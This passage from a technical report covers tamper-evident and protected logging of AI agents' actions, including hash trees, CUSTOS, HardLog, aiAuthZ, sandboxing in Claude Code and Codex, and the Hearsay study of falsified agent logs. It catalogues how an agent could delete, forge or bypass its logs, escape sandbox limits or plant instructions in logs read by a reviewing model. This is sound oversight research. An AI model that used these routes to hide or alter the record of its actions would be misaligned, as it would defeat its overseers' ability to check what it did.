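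Machines can also keep checkpoints for one another. In an extension of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, two machines exchange their latest hashes, and each writes the other's hash into its own log. To hide a change to entries made before the exchange, an intruder then has to alter both logs. This doesn't help if the same agent controls both machines.

Brömme points out that a log run within the same organisation may make tampering visible but still requires outsiders to trust the organisation.

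### Hash trees and short proofs

Checking one old entry in a plain chain takes a lot of data. To verify entry 17 in a log of a million entries against the latest checkpoint, an auditor must recompute the chain from all the later entries, or at least from hashes of their contents. Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits Crosby and Wallach with an efficient solution, the history tree, a hash tree for a growing log.

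The log's hash tree resembles the one that dm-verity uses for disks, but each hash usually combines only two hashes below it. For eight entries, the program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get one hash each for entries 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. It combines these into two hashes, covering entries 1–4 and 5–8, and combines those two into the root hash, which it deposits as the checkpoint.

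To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the owner gives the auditor the entry and three hashes:

1. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
2. The auditor combines this with the hash for entries 1–2, which gives the hash for entries 1–4.
3. The auditor combines that with the hash for entries 5–8 and compares the result with the checkpoint.

Each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't have to see the other entries, which may contain customer data.

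A similar proof shows that the log has only grown between two checkpoints. Suppose yesterday's checkpoint covered entries 1–4 and today's covers entries 1–8. The owner supplies the hash for entries 5–8. The auditor combines it with yesterday's root hash, and the result should equal today's root hash. If the agent changed entry 2 overnight, the result won't match today's root hash. The size of this proof also grows only with the number of levels in the tree.

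When a batch has three entries, Agent Flight Recorder repeats the last hash to fill the fourth place in the tree. The batch then has the same root hash as a batch of four in which the last entry occurs twice. The entry numbers should expose such a copy if the checker reads them. Bernstein avoids the ambiguity by moving an unpaired hash up to the next level unchanged.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder combines the mechanisms so far except for the secret key. It links entries in a hash chain, builds a hash tree for each batch and chains the root hashes of the batches. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, the program computes

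Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

and deposits Rₜ on a blockchain. A missing batch shows because the next one refers to it. With 100 entries per batch, a proof within the batch needs seven hashes, since 2⁷ = 128.

In the paper's measurements, each entry took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Tool calls usually take much longer. About one entry in a hundred took far longer than the median, with a 99th percentile of 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the program had to prepare a blockchain transaction. According to the paper, a finished product could submit the transaction in the background. Most of these measurements used artificial data, but five recordings of a real coding agent, with 38 entries in total, gave a similar pattern.

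They also tested tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. With only the hash chain, the checker found nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the change to the last entry each time, because each entry stores the hash of the one before it and no entry followed the last. With the hash tree, the checker found every edit and deletion. However, an attacker who controls the machine could rebuild the stored tree to match the altered log, and the change would go undetected unless the original tree's root was already on the blockchain.

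Another test created a second version of the log that branched off from the original. Neither the chain nor the tree revealed this, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the log with the root hashes on the blockchain revealed the second version in all ten cases.

The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. An agent that reaches a tool without going through the recorder leaves no entry to protect. The blockchain stores only hashes, so if the agent deletes the log and no other copy exists, the owner can prove that a log existed but can't recover its contents.

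### Protecting an operating system's log with CUSTOS

An operating system's log can grow much faster than an agent's transcript, because the kernel may handle hundreds of thousands of requests from programs per second. Computing a signature for each one would take too long. Paccagnella and colleagues designed CUSTOS to handle this volume. It keeps the signing key and the latest hash in an enclave inside the processor.

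The enclave adds each event to a running hash and signs the result only when an auditor, usually on another machine, asks for it. On the same hardware, CUSTOS handled up to 1,086,956 events a second, while an earlier enclave-based system handled at most 1,266. Demanding programs took 2 to 7% longer to run with CUSTOS than with unprotected logging.

CUSTOS also protects events that no auditor has asked about yet. An intruder who takes over the operating system can change the log file but not the running hash in the enclave, which already includes the earlier events, so the next signature won't match the altered file. With ordinary checkpoints, the latest hash is on a machine that the intruder controls.

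CUSTOS has the auditor include a new random number in each request so that an intruder can't replay an old signed answer. To detect an intruder restarting the logging program with old data, it uses a hardware counter that increases every time the program starts. During a normal shutdown, the program saves its current position in the log and the counter value. If the intruder kills the program before it saves them, or restores an older file, the values don't match at the next start and the program reports an error.

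The counter wears out after about a million uses, so CUSTOS uses it only at startup. The earlier system used its counter after every 50 events. At 1,266 events a second, that counter would reach a million uses in about 11 hours.

CUSTOS depends on the enclave keeping its key secret, and the authors assume that attackers can't extract the key by observing side effects such as memory access. Like other local schemes, CUSTOS protects only events logged before a takeover.

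### A seal for a whole run

NovaFabric signs the record of an entire agent session instead of adding a tag to each entry. It creates a folder, called a run capsule, that contains the session's model calls, tool calls, file changes and information about the software. It then signs and timestamps the capsule and adds an entry for it to an append-only hash tree. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested three kinds of tampering with finished capsules, and the checker rejected all the altered capsules.

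A whole signed session can be easier to hand to an auditor than thousands of separately signed entries. But NovaFabric can't sign a complete session until it ends. If the agent can write to the folder while it works, it can change the record before NovaFabric signs it, and the signature will cover the changed version. This window for undetected changes can last the whole session, compared with one batch in Agent Flight Recorder. For large installations, NovaFabric has a separate collector that signs batches of events as they arrive, which should shorten the window.

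Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists everything that must be trustworthy for the check to mean anything, including the software that captures events, the temporary storage, the timestamp service and the holder of the signing key. Anyone who holds the key can sign a false capsule that no later check will detect. The auditor must also get the public key from somewhere other than the capsule. Otherwise the agent could sign a forged capsule with a new key and enclose the matching public key.

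### Removing entries on purpose

Sometimes an entry has to be removed, for example because a tool printed a password or a customer has a right to have personal data deleted. In a simple hash chain, removing the entry's text looks the same as tampering.

Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt an entry's text and store it separately, so that the chain contains only a hash of the text. To make the text unreadable, the owner has to destroy the entry's key and also destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, because the program can derive the entry's key again from the batch key. The chain remains intact.

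An agent that can delete keys can abuse this convenience to make the record of its own actions unreadable while every hash still matches. The auditor therefore has to try to decrypt the entries as well as check the hashes. For legitimate removals, NovaFabric provides a signed statement that it has removed a secret, without revealing the secret. An auditor who finds a gap can compare it with this statement, but still has to know who was able to sign it.

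## Keeping the log where the agent cannot write

A broken hash chain shows an auditor that somebody changed the log, but it doesn't restore deleted entries. To preserve the entries, the owner has to store the log where the agent has no permission to change it. *HARDLOG*, by Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, cites a figure that analysts found signs of log tampering in 72% of attack investigations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could edit some log files, but usually recognised that these weren't the authoritative copy.

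### The path of one log entry

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent deletes invoice 18 with a shell command. The machine runs Linux, audits commands in the kernel and forwards its logs to a server. The record of the deletion can get lost at any stage.

| Stage | How the record can get lost |
|---|---|
| The harness writes the command to its transcript | An agent at level 2 edits or deletes the transcript |
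| The kernel sees the request to start the deletion program | No audit rule covers the request, so the kernel creates no entry |
| The entry waits in a queue in kernel memory | The machine crashes, the queue overflows, or an attacker with administrator rights overwrites the memory |
| A logging program writes the entry to a local file | An agent at level 3 stops the program or edits the file |
| A forwarding program collects a batch for the server | An agent at level 3 stops the program, or the connection fails |
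| The server stores the entry | Somebody at level 4 edits it, or the server deletes it when its storage period ends |

A log entry is safe from the agent only once it reaches a place the agent can't change. According to Ahmad and colleagues, existing systems may take tens of seconds to get it there, while an attacker can tamper with logs within hundreds of milliseconds of starting an attack.

### Barriers from weakest to strongest

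The table gives the lowest access level at which an agent can normally change or remove stored entries.

| Barrier | Defeated at | How |
|---|---|---|
| Log file that belongs to another account | Level 3 | Edit the file as administrator |
| Append-only attribute | Level 3 | Remove the attribute, then edit the file |
| Logging service without edit or delete functions | Level 3, sometimes level 2 | Edit the service's files, or flood it until it discards old entries |
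| Kernel auditing with locked rules | Level 3 | Delete the log files, or restart the machine with other rules |
| Sandbox or container | Level 2 outside the sandbox | Use a tool that the sandbox doesn't cover |
| Virtual machine with logging outside it | Level 3 on the host machine | Break out of the virtual machine or misuse its connection to the host |
| Remote server | Level 4 | Use a password or key that allows changes on the server |
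| Write-once storage with a retention period | None of the four, in the strictest mode | Wait until the period ends, or close the whole storage account |

#### Separate accounts and append-only files

Paccagnella and colleagues point out that ordinary operating systems protect their logs only with the usual access controls. It helps to run the agent's commands under a different account from the program that writes the log. The bookkeeper could create an account for those commands, give it access to the invoices, and let the harness write the log under her own account.

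The permissions on the log's folder matter too. On Linux, permission to delete or rename a file normally comes from the folder that contains it, so an agent with write access to that folder can delete a log it can't open and put another file in its place.

Linux can also mark a file as append-only. Programs can then add text at the end, but they can't overwrite, shorten, rename or delete the file, even under the owner's account. This suits a harness that shares an account with the agent, but an agent at level 3 can remove the mark with one command. On FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, the administrator can raise the security level so that nobody can remove the mark until the machine restarts.

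Append-only files make log rotation harder, because the program that renames full log files and starts new ones needs permission to remove the append-only mark. The mark also doesn't stop an agent at level 2 from adding a false entry, such as a line about a backup that never ran, and nothing in the file distinguishes that line from one the harness wrote.

#### Logging services and kernel auditing

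A logging service addresses part of this problem by running under its own account, accepting new entries over a local connection and giving ordinary programs no way to edit old ones. The service can get the sender's process and account from the kernel and store them with each entry, along with its own timestamp. The agent can still send a false entry, but it can't attribute the entry to another account.

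Many logging services delete their oldest entries when they reach a size limit. An agent at level 2 may therefore be able to remove an old entry by sending many new ones, even without permission to delete anything. Limiting how fast each program can send entries slows this down but can also cause the service to drop genuine entries.

Kernel auditing doesn't depend on the harness reporting anything. The administrator chooses which requests to the kernel create a log entry, and can then lock these rules until the next restart. With the lock on, an agent at level 3 can't switch off the rules, but it can delete the log files or restart the machine, though a restart is easy to notice.

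Linux also records, for each process, the account that originally logged in, and this record normally stays the same when the process gains administrator rights. If the bookkeeper and her agent share a login, the log entry shows that invoice 18 was deleted from her session, but somebody has to trace which program started which to find out whether she or the agent deleted it. Giving the agent a separate login avoids this work.

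### Sandboxes in coding agents

A sandbox protects the log by keeping the agent at level 1. This can stop the agent from changing even an ordinary file in the user's home folder, as long as the file is outside the sandbox's writable folders and every tool runs inside the sandbox.

#### Claude Code

Claude Code keeps its transcripts in `.claude/projects` in the user's home folder, with a subfolder for each working folder and a file for each session. Willison (2025) found 379 MB of them on his machine. He writes that Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and that a setting can postpone the deletion for 274 years but not switch it off entirely.

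With the optional sandbox on, shell commands can write only to the working folder by default, so they normally can't change the transcripts. According to Anthropic, the sandbox also blocks changes to Claude Code's `settings.json` files, so a command can't loosen the rules that apply to it. The documentation doesn't list the transcripts as protected in this way, so if a user starts Claude Code in the home folder itself, which puts the transcripts inside the working folder, sandboxed commands can probably edit them.

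The sandbox has several gaps that matter for a log:

- It covers shell commands but not the built-in tools for editing files, which rely on the harness's permission checks.
- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.
- When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may try it again outside. This normally needs the user's approval, and administrators can forbid it.
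- Access to the control socket of Docker, a common container program, effectively gives a command access to the whole machine.

Claude Code's permission checks for file tools depend on the mode. According to Anthropic, several subscription plans start in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic also says that the mode that skips permission prompts no longer prompts before writes to sensitive folders such as `.git` and `.claude`.

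#### Codex

Codex applies its sandbox by default. According to OpenAI, the Linux version first makes the whole file system read-only for the agent's commands, then makes the permitted folders writable, and then makes certain subfolders read-only again. These subfolders include `.git`, which holds the version history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings. The macOS version protects the same two, according to OpenAI's *codex-core*.

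Codex normally stores its session files in a `.codex` folder in the user's home folder. In an ordinary project, this `.codex` folder is outside the workspace. If the user starts Codex in the home folder, the special rule for `.codex` should still keep commands from changing the session files.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that combine rules for files and network destinations. On Linux, narrower file rules take precedence over broader ones, so the bookkeeper could allow writing to her accounts folder while blocking a log folder inside it. Codex's default sandbox also has no network access, according to OpenAI. A command inside it therefore can't contact a log server, even with the password.

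#### The whole harness inside a container

Anthropic offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that runs the entire Claude Code process in a sandbox. Users can also run Claude Code in a container, which gives a group of programs its own view of the file system. Either the sandbox or the container then restricts the file tools and extensions as well as shell commands.

But the harness has to write its transcripts somewhere, and Anthropic tells users of the sandbox runtime to allow writes to `.claude` in their home folder. The agent's commands run inside the same boundary, so they can write there too unless another rule blocks them. The stronger sandbox protects the rest of the machine better than the sandbox for shell commands alone, but it may protect the transcript less well. Anthropic suggests running the sandbox for shell commands inside a container, which restricts those commands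 further. The owner can also have a program outside the container collect the log.

An agent that can write to the `.claude` folder could also affect later sessions. Anthropic warns that a session could add configuration that Claude Code will run outside the sandbox the next time it starts, so an agent at level 1 could get commands to run at level 2. On Linux, the runtime reliably blocks the known dangerous paths at the top of the project, but not in folders that the session creates later, so Anthropic recommends reviewing those folders after unattended runs.

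### Virtual machines, servers and write-once storage

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the agent can have administrator rights inside it without having any on the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine. The host can record network connections and changes to the virtual disk from outside, but these records don't by themselves show which command caused them. To record that, a program inside the virtual machine has to send log entries out. An agent at level 3 inside the virtual machine can stop that program or make it send false entries, but can't edit entries already sent. A shared folder that gives the agent write access to the logs would remove this protection.

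Ahmad and colleagues considered virtualization for protecting logs but found that it reduced performance. If the logs share a disk with the operating system, the protection slows down all disk access, so they would put the logs on a separate disk. They also cite a slowdown of up to 20% for one lightweight alternative when programs call it often. These drawbacks matter less to someone who runs the agent in a virtual machine anyway.

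Storing the log on a remote server puts it out of reach of an agent at level 3, which would need credentials for the server to change old entries. The sending machine should have a key that only permits adding entries. If the key also permits deletion, an agent that steals it reaches level 4. The harness's environment variables are a bad place for the key because shell commands inherit them. Claude Code has a setting that withholds Anthropic and cloud provider credentials from the commands it runs, but those commands may still inherit a key for another log service.

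Write-once storage with a retention period protects against the server's administrators too. Amazon S3, for instance, has a mode in which nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a locked file or shorten its retention period. A weaker mode lets users with a special permission do both. Even in the strict mode, somebody who can close the account can eventually get the data deleted that way.

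An agent with permission to upload files can still mislead a careless auditor by uploading a forged log under the same name as the genuine one. S3 keeps both versions, but a request for the file by name returns the newer one, so the auditor has to look for earlier versions.

### Waiting for each entry or sending batches

A system could avoid losing log entries on the way to safe storage by holding up each event until its entry has arrived. Ahmad and colleagues measured the delay that keeps operating systems from doing this. Sending a single 512-byte block to a fast internal drive took 19.4 microseconds, while sending 2,000 blocks together took 534.9 microseconds, or about 0.27 microseconds per block. Most of the time for a single block goes into starting the transfer, which takes about as long however much data follows.

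A busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of audit entries per second. At 300,000 entries, waiting for each one in turn would take

300,000 × 19.4 µs ≈ 5.8 seconds

for every second of work, even without a network. Batches avoid the delay, but they leave entries exposed while they wait, much like entries between two checkpoints. If an attacker with administrator rights deletes them, a hash chain with a secret key could show the gap, but couldn't restore what was in it.

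Waiting for a server to confirm each entry in the log of an agent's tool calls adds relatively little delay, because the model already needs time to write each call. In tests of the aiAuthZ gateway, a call to the model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so waiting another 100 milliseconds for confirmation would add about 1 to 9%. It is therefore practical for a harness to wait for confirmation before running each command, while the kernel's much more detailed log needs a compromise.

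### HardLog

HardLog makes that compromise by waiting only for the entries that matter most. It stores them on a small separate computer, the audit device, which accepts new entries but does not let the monitored machine change or delete old ones. Ahmad and colleagues built a prototype for $120 from a development board and an ordinary solid-state drive, and connected it by USB.

#### What happens to an event

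The prototype logs 44 kinds of system calls, which are requests that programs make to the kernel. It treats 11 of them as critical because attackers typically use them to run their own code. These 11 start or trace a program, or change permissions. The other 33 include calls that read, write and delete files and use the network.

For each event, the kernel puts an entry in a buffer in the machine's memory. If the event is critical, the program waits until the device confirms that it has received everything in the buffer. Otherwise the program continues, and HardLog sends the entry a few milliseconds later.

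When the bookkeeper's agent deletes invoice 18, starting the deletion program is a critical event, so the log entry for it reaches the device before the program runs. The deletion itself is not a critical event, so its entry is sent afterward. An agent with administrator rights could try to erase that second entry before it reaches the device, but the device would already have the entry for starting the program.

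#### The delay bound

The longest delay for a non-critical entry is

d = 2t + c,

where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and receive confirmation, and c is the time it takes to interrupt other tasks. The factor of 2 covers an entry that arrives just after HardLog has started sending. It has to wait for that transfer to finish and then for its own. Sending a 1 MB buffer took 5.9 milliseconds, so 2t is about 12 milliseconds.

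An attacker without administrator rights might try to lengthen this delay by overloading the machine. HardLog therefore gives the sending task the highest priority, shields it from most interruptions and reserves part of the processor's cache for it. In each test run, 12 threads each made 10,000 very fast system calls. Over 1,000 runs for each buffer size, the longest delay was under 15 milliseconds with a 1 MB buffer and 83 milliseconds with a 10 MB buffer.

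Ahmad and colleagues argue that 15 milliseconds is short enough because an attacker typically needs hundreds of milliseconds to take control and delete logs. But attacks in Mishra and Sekar's tests gained administrator rights within 15 milliseconds, which suggests the margin is smaller. An attack that fast could tamper with the last few non-critical entries, but not with entries the device had already received.

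#### The slowdown

Across eight common programs, HardLog slowed the machine by 6.3% on average, compared with 9.5% for auditd, the standard Linux logging program, which stores its log unprotected on the same machine. The slowdown varied widely between programs. The database Redis ran 48% slower with HardLog and 64% slower with auditd, because it makes many small requests. The mathematics program GNU Octave was slower with HardLog than with auditd, because it triggered 73 critical events per second and had to wait for the device each time.

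Coding agents start many short programs when they build and test software, so they may resemble GNU Octave more than the other programs tested, although the paper includes no tests with an agent. HardLog's rules let an administrator stop waiting for certain critical events if they occur too often, but this leaves those entries exposed for a short time.

#### Storage and retrieval

Commercial write-once drives also prevent changes to old entries, but the owner has to replace them when they fill up. In the tests, a write-once USB drive took 128 milliseconds for 1 MB, about 22 times as long as HardLog's device. If the owner retrieves the log through an attacker-controlled machine, the owner has no proof that it came from the drive.

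HardLog's device uses its own key to set up an encrypted connection with the administrator. The monitored machine only passes the messages along, so it can't forge a reply or a command to delete entries. It can still block the messages, and the administrator then has to recover the machine or collect the device.

When the device is nearly full, it stops accepting entries, and the machine blocks any program that would create a new one. This prevents an attacker from pushing out old entries with a flood of new ones, but it also means a full device can halt work. Ahmad and colleagues expect a company machine to produce at most about a gigabyte of logs per day, so a 64 GB device would last about two months.

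#### An agent with administrator rights from the start

HardLog assumes that the operating system can be trusted until an attacker takes it over, and ignores anything logged afterwards. An agent that starts at level 3 can disable the logging at any time. If it does so with a shell command, the entry for starting that command should reach the device before logging stops. The record would then end with that command, and an auditor would have no evidence from the machine of what happened next.

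### aiAuthZ

The aiAuthZ gateway applies the same separation to tool calls instead of system calls. It keeps its log, the users' keys and the rules on a separate machine, out of reach of the agent's runtime, which corresponds to the harness. The gateway adds each decision to a hash chain before it returns an answer, so the agent can't get permission and then suppress the entry.

By default, the gateway only decides whether to allow a call, and the agent's runtime carries it out. A log entry for an approved payment therefore shows that the agent had permission to pay, but doesn't prove that the payment happened. The gateway can also forward approved calls itself, which makes the entry better evidence that the action took place.

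Kodathala reports that a decision, including two encrypted database writes, took between 0.006 and 0.03 milliseconds. This is surprisingly fast, given that Ahmad and colleagues needed about 0.02 milliseconds to send one small block to a fast drive. Kodathala's figure probably doesn't include waiting for the drive to confirm the writes, so a crash might still lose the latest entries. It also excludes the time spent on the network connection between the two machines.

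#### What an administrator can still rewrite

Kodathala acknowledges that somebody with full access to the gateway's database could rewrite the entire log, because its hash chain uses no secret key. Only checkpoints kept elsewhere would reveal the change. aiAuthZ provides the latest hash on request, but the operator has to arrange to store it elsewhere.

The gateway's operator could also forge a user's instructions, because the gateway holds the users' HMAC keys. The operator can therefore use the log to confirm that a message came from the bookkeeper, but an outsider who distrusts the operator cannot. Kodathala suggests digital signatures for such cases.

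#### Closing the way around the gateway

The agent can bypass the log if it has tools that don't go through the gateway. aiAuthZ includes a program that checks the configuration of common agent runtimes for such tools. A second measure puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, without access to the host's files. The third and, in Kodathala's view, strongest measure keeps all passwords for outside services on the gateway, so an agent that bypasses the gateway has no passwords for those services.

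### Costs of a separate log

#### Administration

Someone has to run the server, renew its keys, monitor its storage and notice when a machine stops sending logs. Paccagnella and colleagues report that write-once storage and trusted remote servers are little used, and conclude that they don't suit the demands of operating system logs. That objection is weaker for tool-call logs, which are much smaller.

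The administrator can accidentally give the agent access to the log server. For instance, the bookkeeper might manage the server from the laptop where her agent runs and save the password there. She needs to manage it from a different device, or have someone who doesn't use the agent manage it.

In a company, individual users can also weaken the barriers. The University of Vermont notes that users can't override a central rule denying Claude Code's tools access to a path, but they can expand what sandboxed commands may read. Administrators can lock the reading rules too, according to Anthropic, but they can't stop a developer from adding to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

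#### Privacy

Anthropic warns that a complete log of an agent's work contains whatever the agent has seen, including passwords. Forwarding the transcript copies those passwords to the server, and write-once storage may keep them there for years. If the agent shares the bookkeeper's account, kernel auditing also records her own activity.

Removing secrets before sending helps, but the program that removes them can also remove evidence. Like Agent Flight Recorder, aiAuthZ puts only a hash of the contents of messages and tool calls into the chain, so it can delete the encrypted contents when their storage period ends. The log also records each deletion.

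After the owner deletes the contents, the remaining hash may still reveal them if they were short or predictable. Somebody who suspects that a message was "pay invoice 18" can hash that phrase and compare the result with the remaining hash. On write-once storage, the owner can't delete the encrypted contents and has to destroy the key instead.

#### The log server as a target

A central log server attracts attackers because it holds records and secrets from many machines. An attacker who takes it over can hide traces of attacks on all those machines. aiAuthZ's gateway is an even more valuable target because it also stores the users' keys and the passwords for outside services.

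The owner can limit the damage from a compromised log server by having each machine send its entries to the server. If the server instead logs in to the machines to fetch them, whoever controls the server can also get into the machines. HardLog's audit device exposes only one connection to the monitored machine, and Ahmad and colleagues suggest running it on a very small operating system, which leaves fewer places for errors.

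Log entries can carry an attack, because they contain text that the agent chose or that came from web pages it read. This matters most when another language model reads the logs, as in METR's investigation of more than a thousand transcripts. An entry might contain instructions to ignore or delete a session. The model that reads the logs should therefore not have permission to change them.

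## Events left out of the log or invented

A server that the agent can't reach protects the log entries that arrive there. Like hash chains and signatures, it doesn't help if the harness never recorded an event or logged one that didn't happen. To find missing or invented entries, an auditor needs a second record of the same events from a source other than the harness.

The bookkeeper already checks for missing and invented payments by comparing her books with the bank statement. A payment that is only on the statement is missing from the books, and one that is only in the books may never have happened.

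### Two histories with the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that some claims can't be confirmed from a log that the agent or its operator wrote. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March, and the agent's log is the only list of those emails. March could have gone in either of two ways:

- The agent sent emails A and B, both with approval, and logged both.
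- The agent sent A and B with approval and C without, and logged only A and B.

The log is identical in both cases, and so are its hashes, signatures and checkpoints. Any check that reads only the log must give the same result in both. Whether it accepts or rejects the claim, it will be wrong in one of the two cases, so the log alone can't settle whether the agent sent C.

A more careful auditor or a more capable model can't solve this problem, because the missing information isn't in the log. The same is true of invented entries, since a log that lists a nightly backup looks the same whether the backup ran or the harness made it up. The paper's proof doesn't cover invented entries, because it assumes that the agent and its operator may leave events out but never make them up. Without that assumption, the log proves even less.

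A claim that an agent sent no unapproved emails is easier to disprove than to confirm. A single unapproved email disproves it, if the auditor has a complete list of approvals that neither the agent nor its operator could edit. To confirm it, the auditor needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email, such as the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing message has to pass through.

### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

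*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a hypothetical firm whose agent logs three emails, while the mail gateway lists four from the agent's account. The log has a valid signature and an intact hash chain, and another team runs the gateway.

The gateway's list shows that a fourth email went out, but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm's approval server holds no approval for the email, but the paper doesn't conclude that the agent broke the rule, because the sender is unknown. The auditor might have been able to decide if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message. A separate mail account for the agent would also help identify the sender.

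The gateway would also miss a document that the agent uploaded to a website and shared from there.

### The Hearsay study

An incomplete log can still contain clues to what it omits, such as a customer's reply to an email that the log doesn't mention. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often readers notice that a log is wrong and whether a second record works better.

The researchers ran five coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from public software projects. Each harness attempted each task twice, with at most seven minutes per run, which made 140 runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and another 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A further 84 runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with three of the harnesses.

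#### Logs that outsiders can't check

The researchers also searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex and Gemini CLI, for a log that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log but wrote it themselves, and the other thirteen had nothing similar. The study excluded Claude Code because it required public source code.

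A language model read the code and had to cite the file and line for each judgement. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last, where the first had given none. People checked some of the study's other judgements about the frameworks, but not this one, so the finding depends on the two models having read the code correctly.

#### A false log with a valid hash chain

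Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to aider's log and modified aider to write false logs. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph in which the model supposedly reported that all tests had passed. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs. A secret key would have made no difference, because aider would have used it to compute correct tags for the false entries.

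#### Missing tool calls in SWE-agent

Unmodified harnesses can leave gaps in the log too. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, or added an argument that SWE-agent doesn't allow, the harness rejected the reply and requested a new one. It notified the model of the rejection but didn't save the rejected reply or the rejection.

As a result, the logs of 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5 lack tool calls that the model made. Of 412 calls, 37 are missing, and refusals explain 35 of them. The refused calls didn't run, so leaving them out probably doesn't hide changes to any files, but it does hide what the model tried to do. The bookkeeper would want to know, for example, if her agent had tried to delete a folder of invoices and the harness had refused.

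Such gaps were less common in the study as a whole. Of 365 unaltered logs, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent, but a reader can't tell from a log alone whether it is one of them.

#### Models and people as readers

Three models read the log, the final code changes and the output of the test that had failed before the run. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 91% of the Claude-driven runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 74%. Given only the final code, none named it correctly in more than 17%.

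The models were much worse at judging their evidence. The researchers asked them to quote the passages behind each answer and to mark which passages rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude marked 87% of its quotations this way, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage confirmed only 69%. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini.

To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers made altered copies of 115 logs. In each copy, they removed, changed or added one item, such as a tool call or its output. To make the changes hard to spot, they revised their method until Claude, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. The models then judged each original and each altered copy in separate sessions. Three people also judged every copy, and the majority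 decided.

| Reader | Altered logs reported | Unaltered logs wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most altered logs, but largely because it flagged so many logs as altered. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 logs, 10 of them altered. At these rates, most of the logs flagged by either model would be false alarms. Gemini would flag about 9 altered logs and about 410 unaltered ones, while Claude would flag about 5 altered logs and about 50 unaltered ones.

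Omissions were especially hard to recognise. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether each aider log, false or honest, was a faithful account of the run. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones, so its answers were no use for telling them apart.

Claude did much better with the invented paragraph, objecting to it in all 14 logs when asked about the log's accuracy. The paragraph described a test run, but the log contained no output from one. An invented entry can contradict the rest of a log in this way, but an omission may not create any contradiction. When asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

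### Comparing the log with a second record

A harness has to send messages to the model and act on the machine, so the study's second writer records both. A proxy that Dai and colleagues placed between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and a separate monitor recorded every process that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to a ledger outside the harness's control. Another program copied the harness's log as the harness wrote it, so that later edits would show.

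The proxy also receives the output of tools, because the harness includes that output in its next request to the model. The comparison then works as follows:

1. A program splits the harness's log into items. Each item is a piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool.
2. It looks for each item from the model traffic in the log. An item that is missing from the log is an omission.
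3. It looks for each item from the log in the ledger. An item that is missing from the ledger is invented or changed.
4. It ignores findings that match a short list of exemptions, such as notes that the harness normally writes for itself.

If the model asks to delete invoice 18 and the harness leaves the request out of its log, step 2 finds the request in the ledger. If the harness logs a backup that never ran, step 3 reports the entry because the ledger has no matching text. Step 3 also detects a changed amount, such as 2,100 in the log where the model traffic contains 1,200.

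The comparison takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format to split the log into items. The ledger needs slightly more storage than the logs, but in the study it took 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every version.

#### Detection and false alarms

The comparison found all 28 of aider's falsehoods. The researchers then tested it on altered copies of logs from the other runs, using rules they had written at different times.

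| Logs | Alterations reported | Unaltered logs wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude runs, on which the rules were written | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions, 1 of 115 with later ones |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs with cline and opencode, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

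The results on the Claude runs are the weakest evidence, because the rules were written for those logs and the comparison could also use the original of each altered copy. On the DeepSeek runs, the comparison checked each log on its own and found 38 of 43 invented events, all 28 changes and 43 of 44 omissions.

The false-alarm rate for the DeepSeek runs is less reliable because the researchers added some exemptions after seeing the logs. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because runs often end before the harness sends the last tool output back to the model, which leaves that genuine output missing from the model traffic.

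The GPT-5.5 runs avoid this problem because the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before the runs began. The comparison made no false reports of inventions or changes in the 84 unaltered logs. It reported tool calls missing from 15 of them, and SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls.

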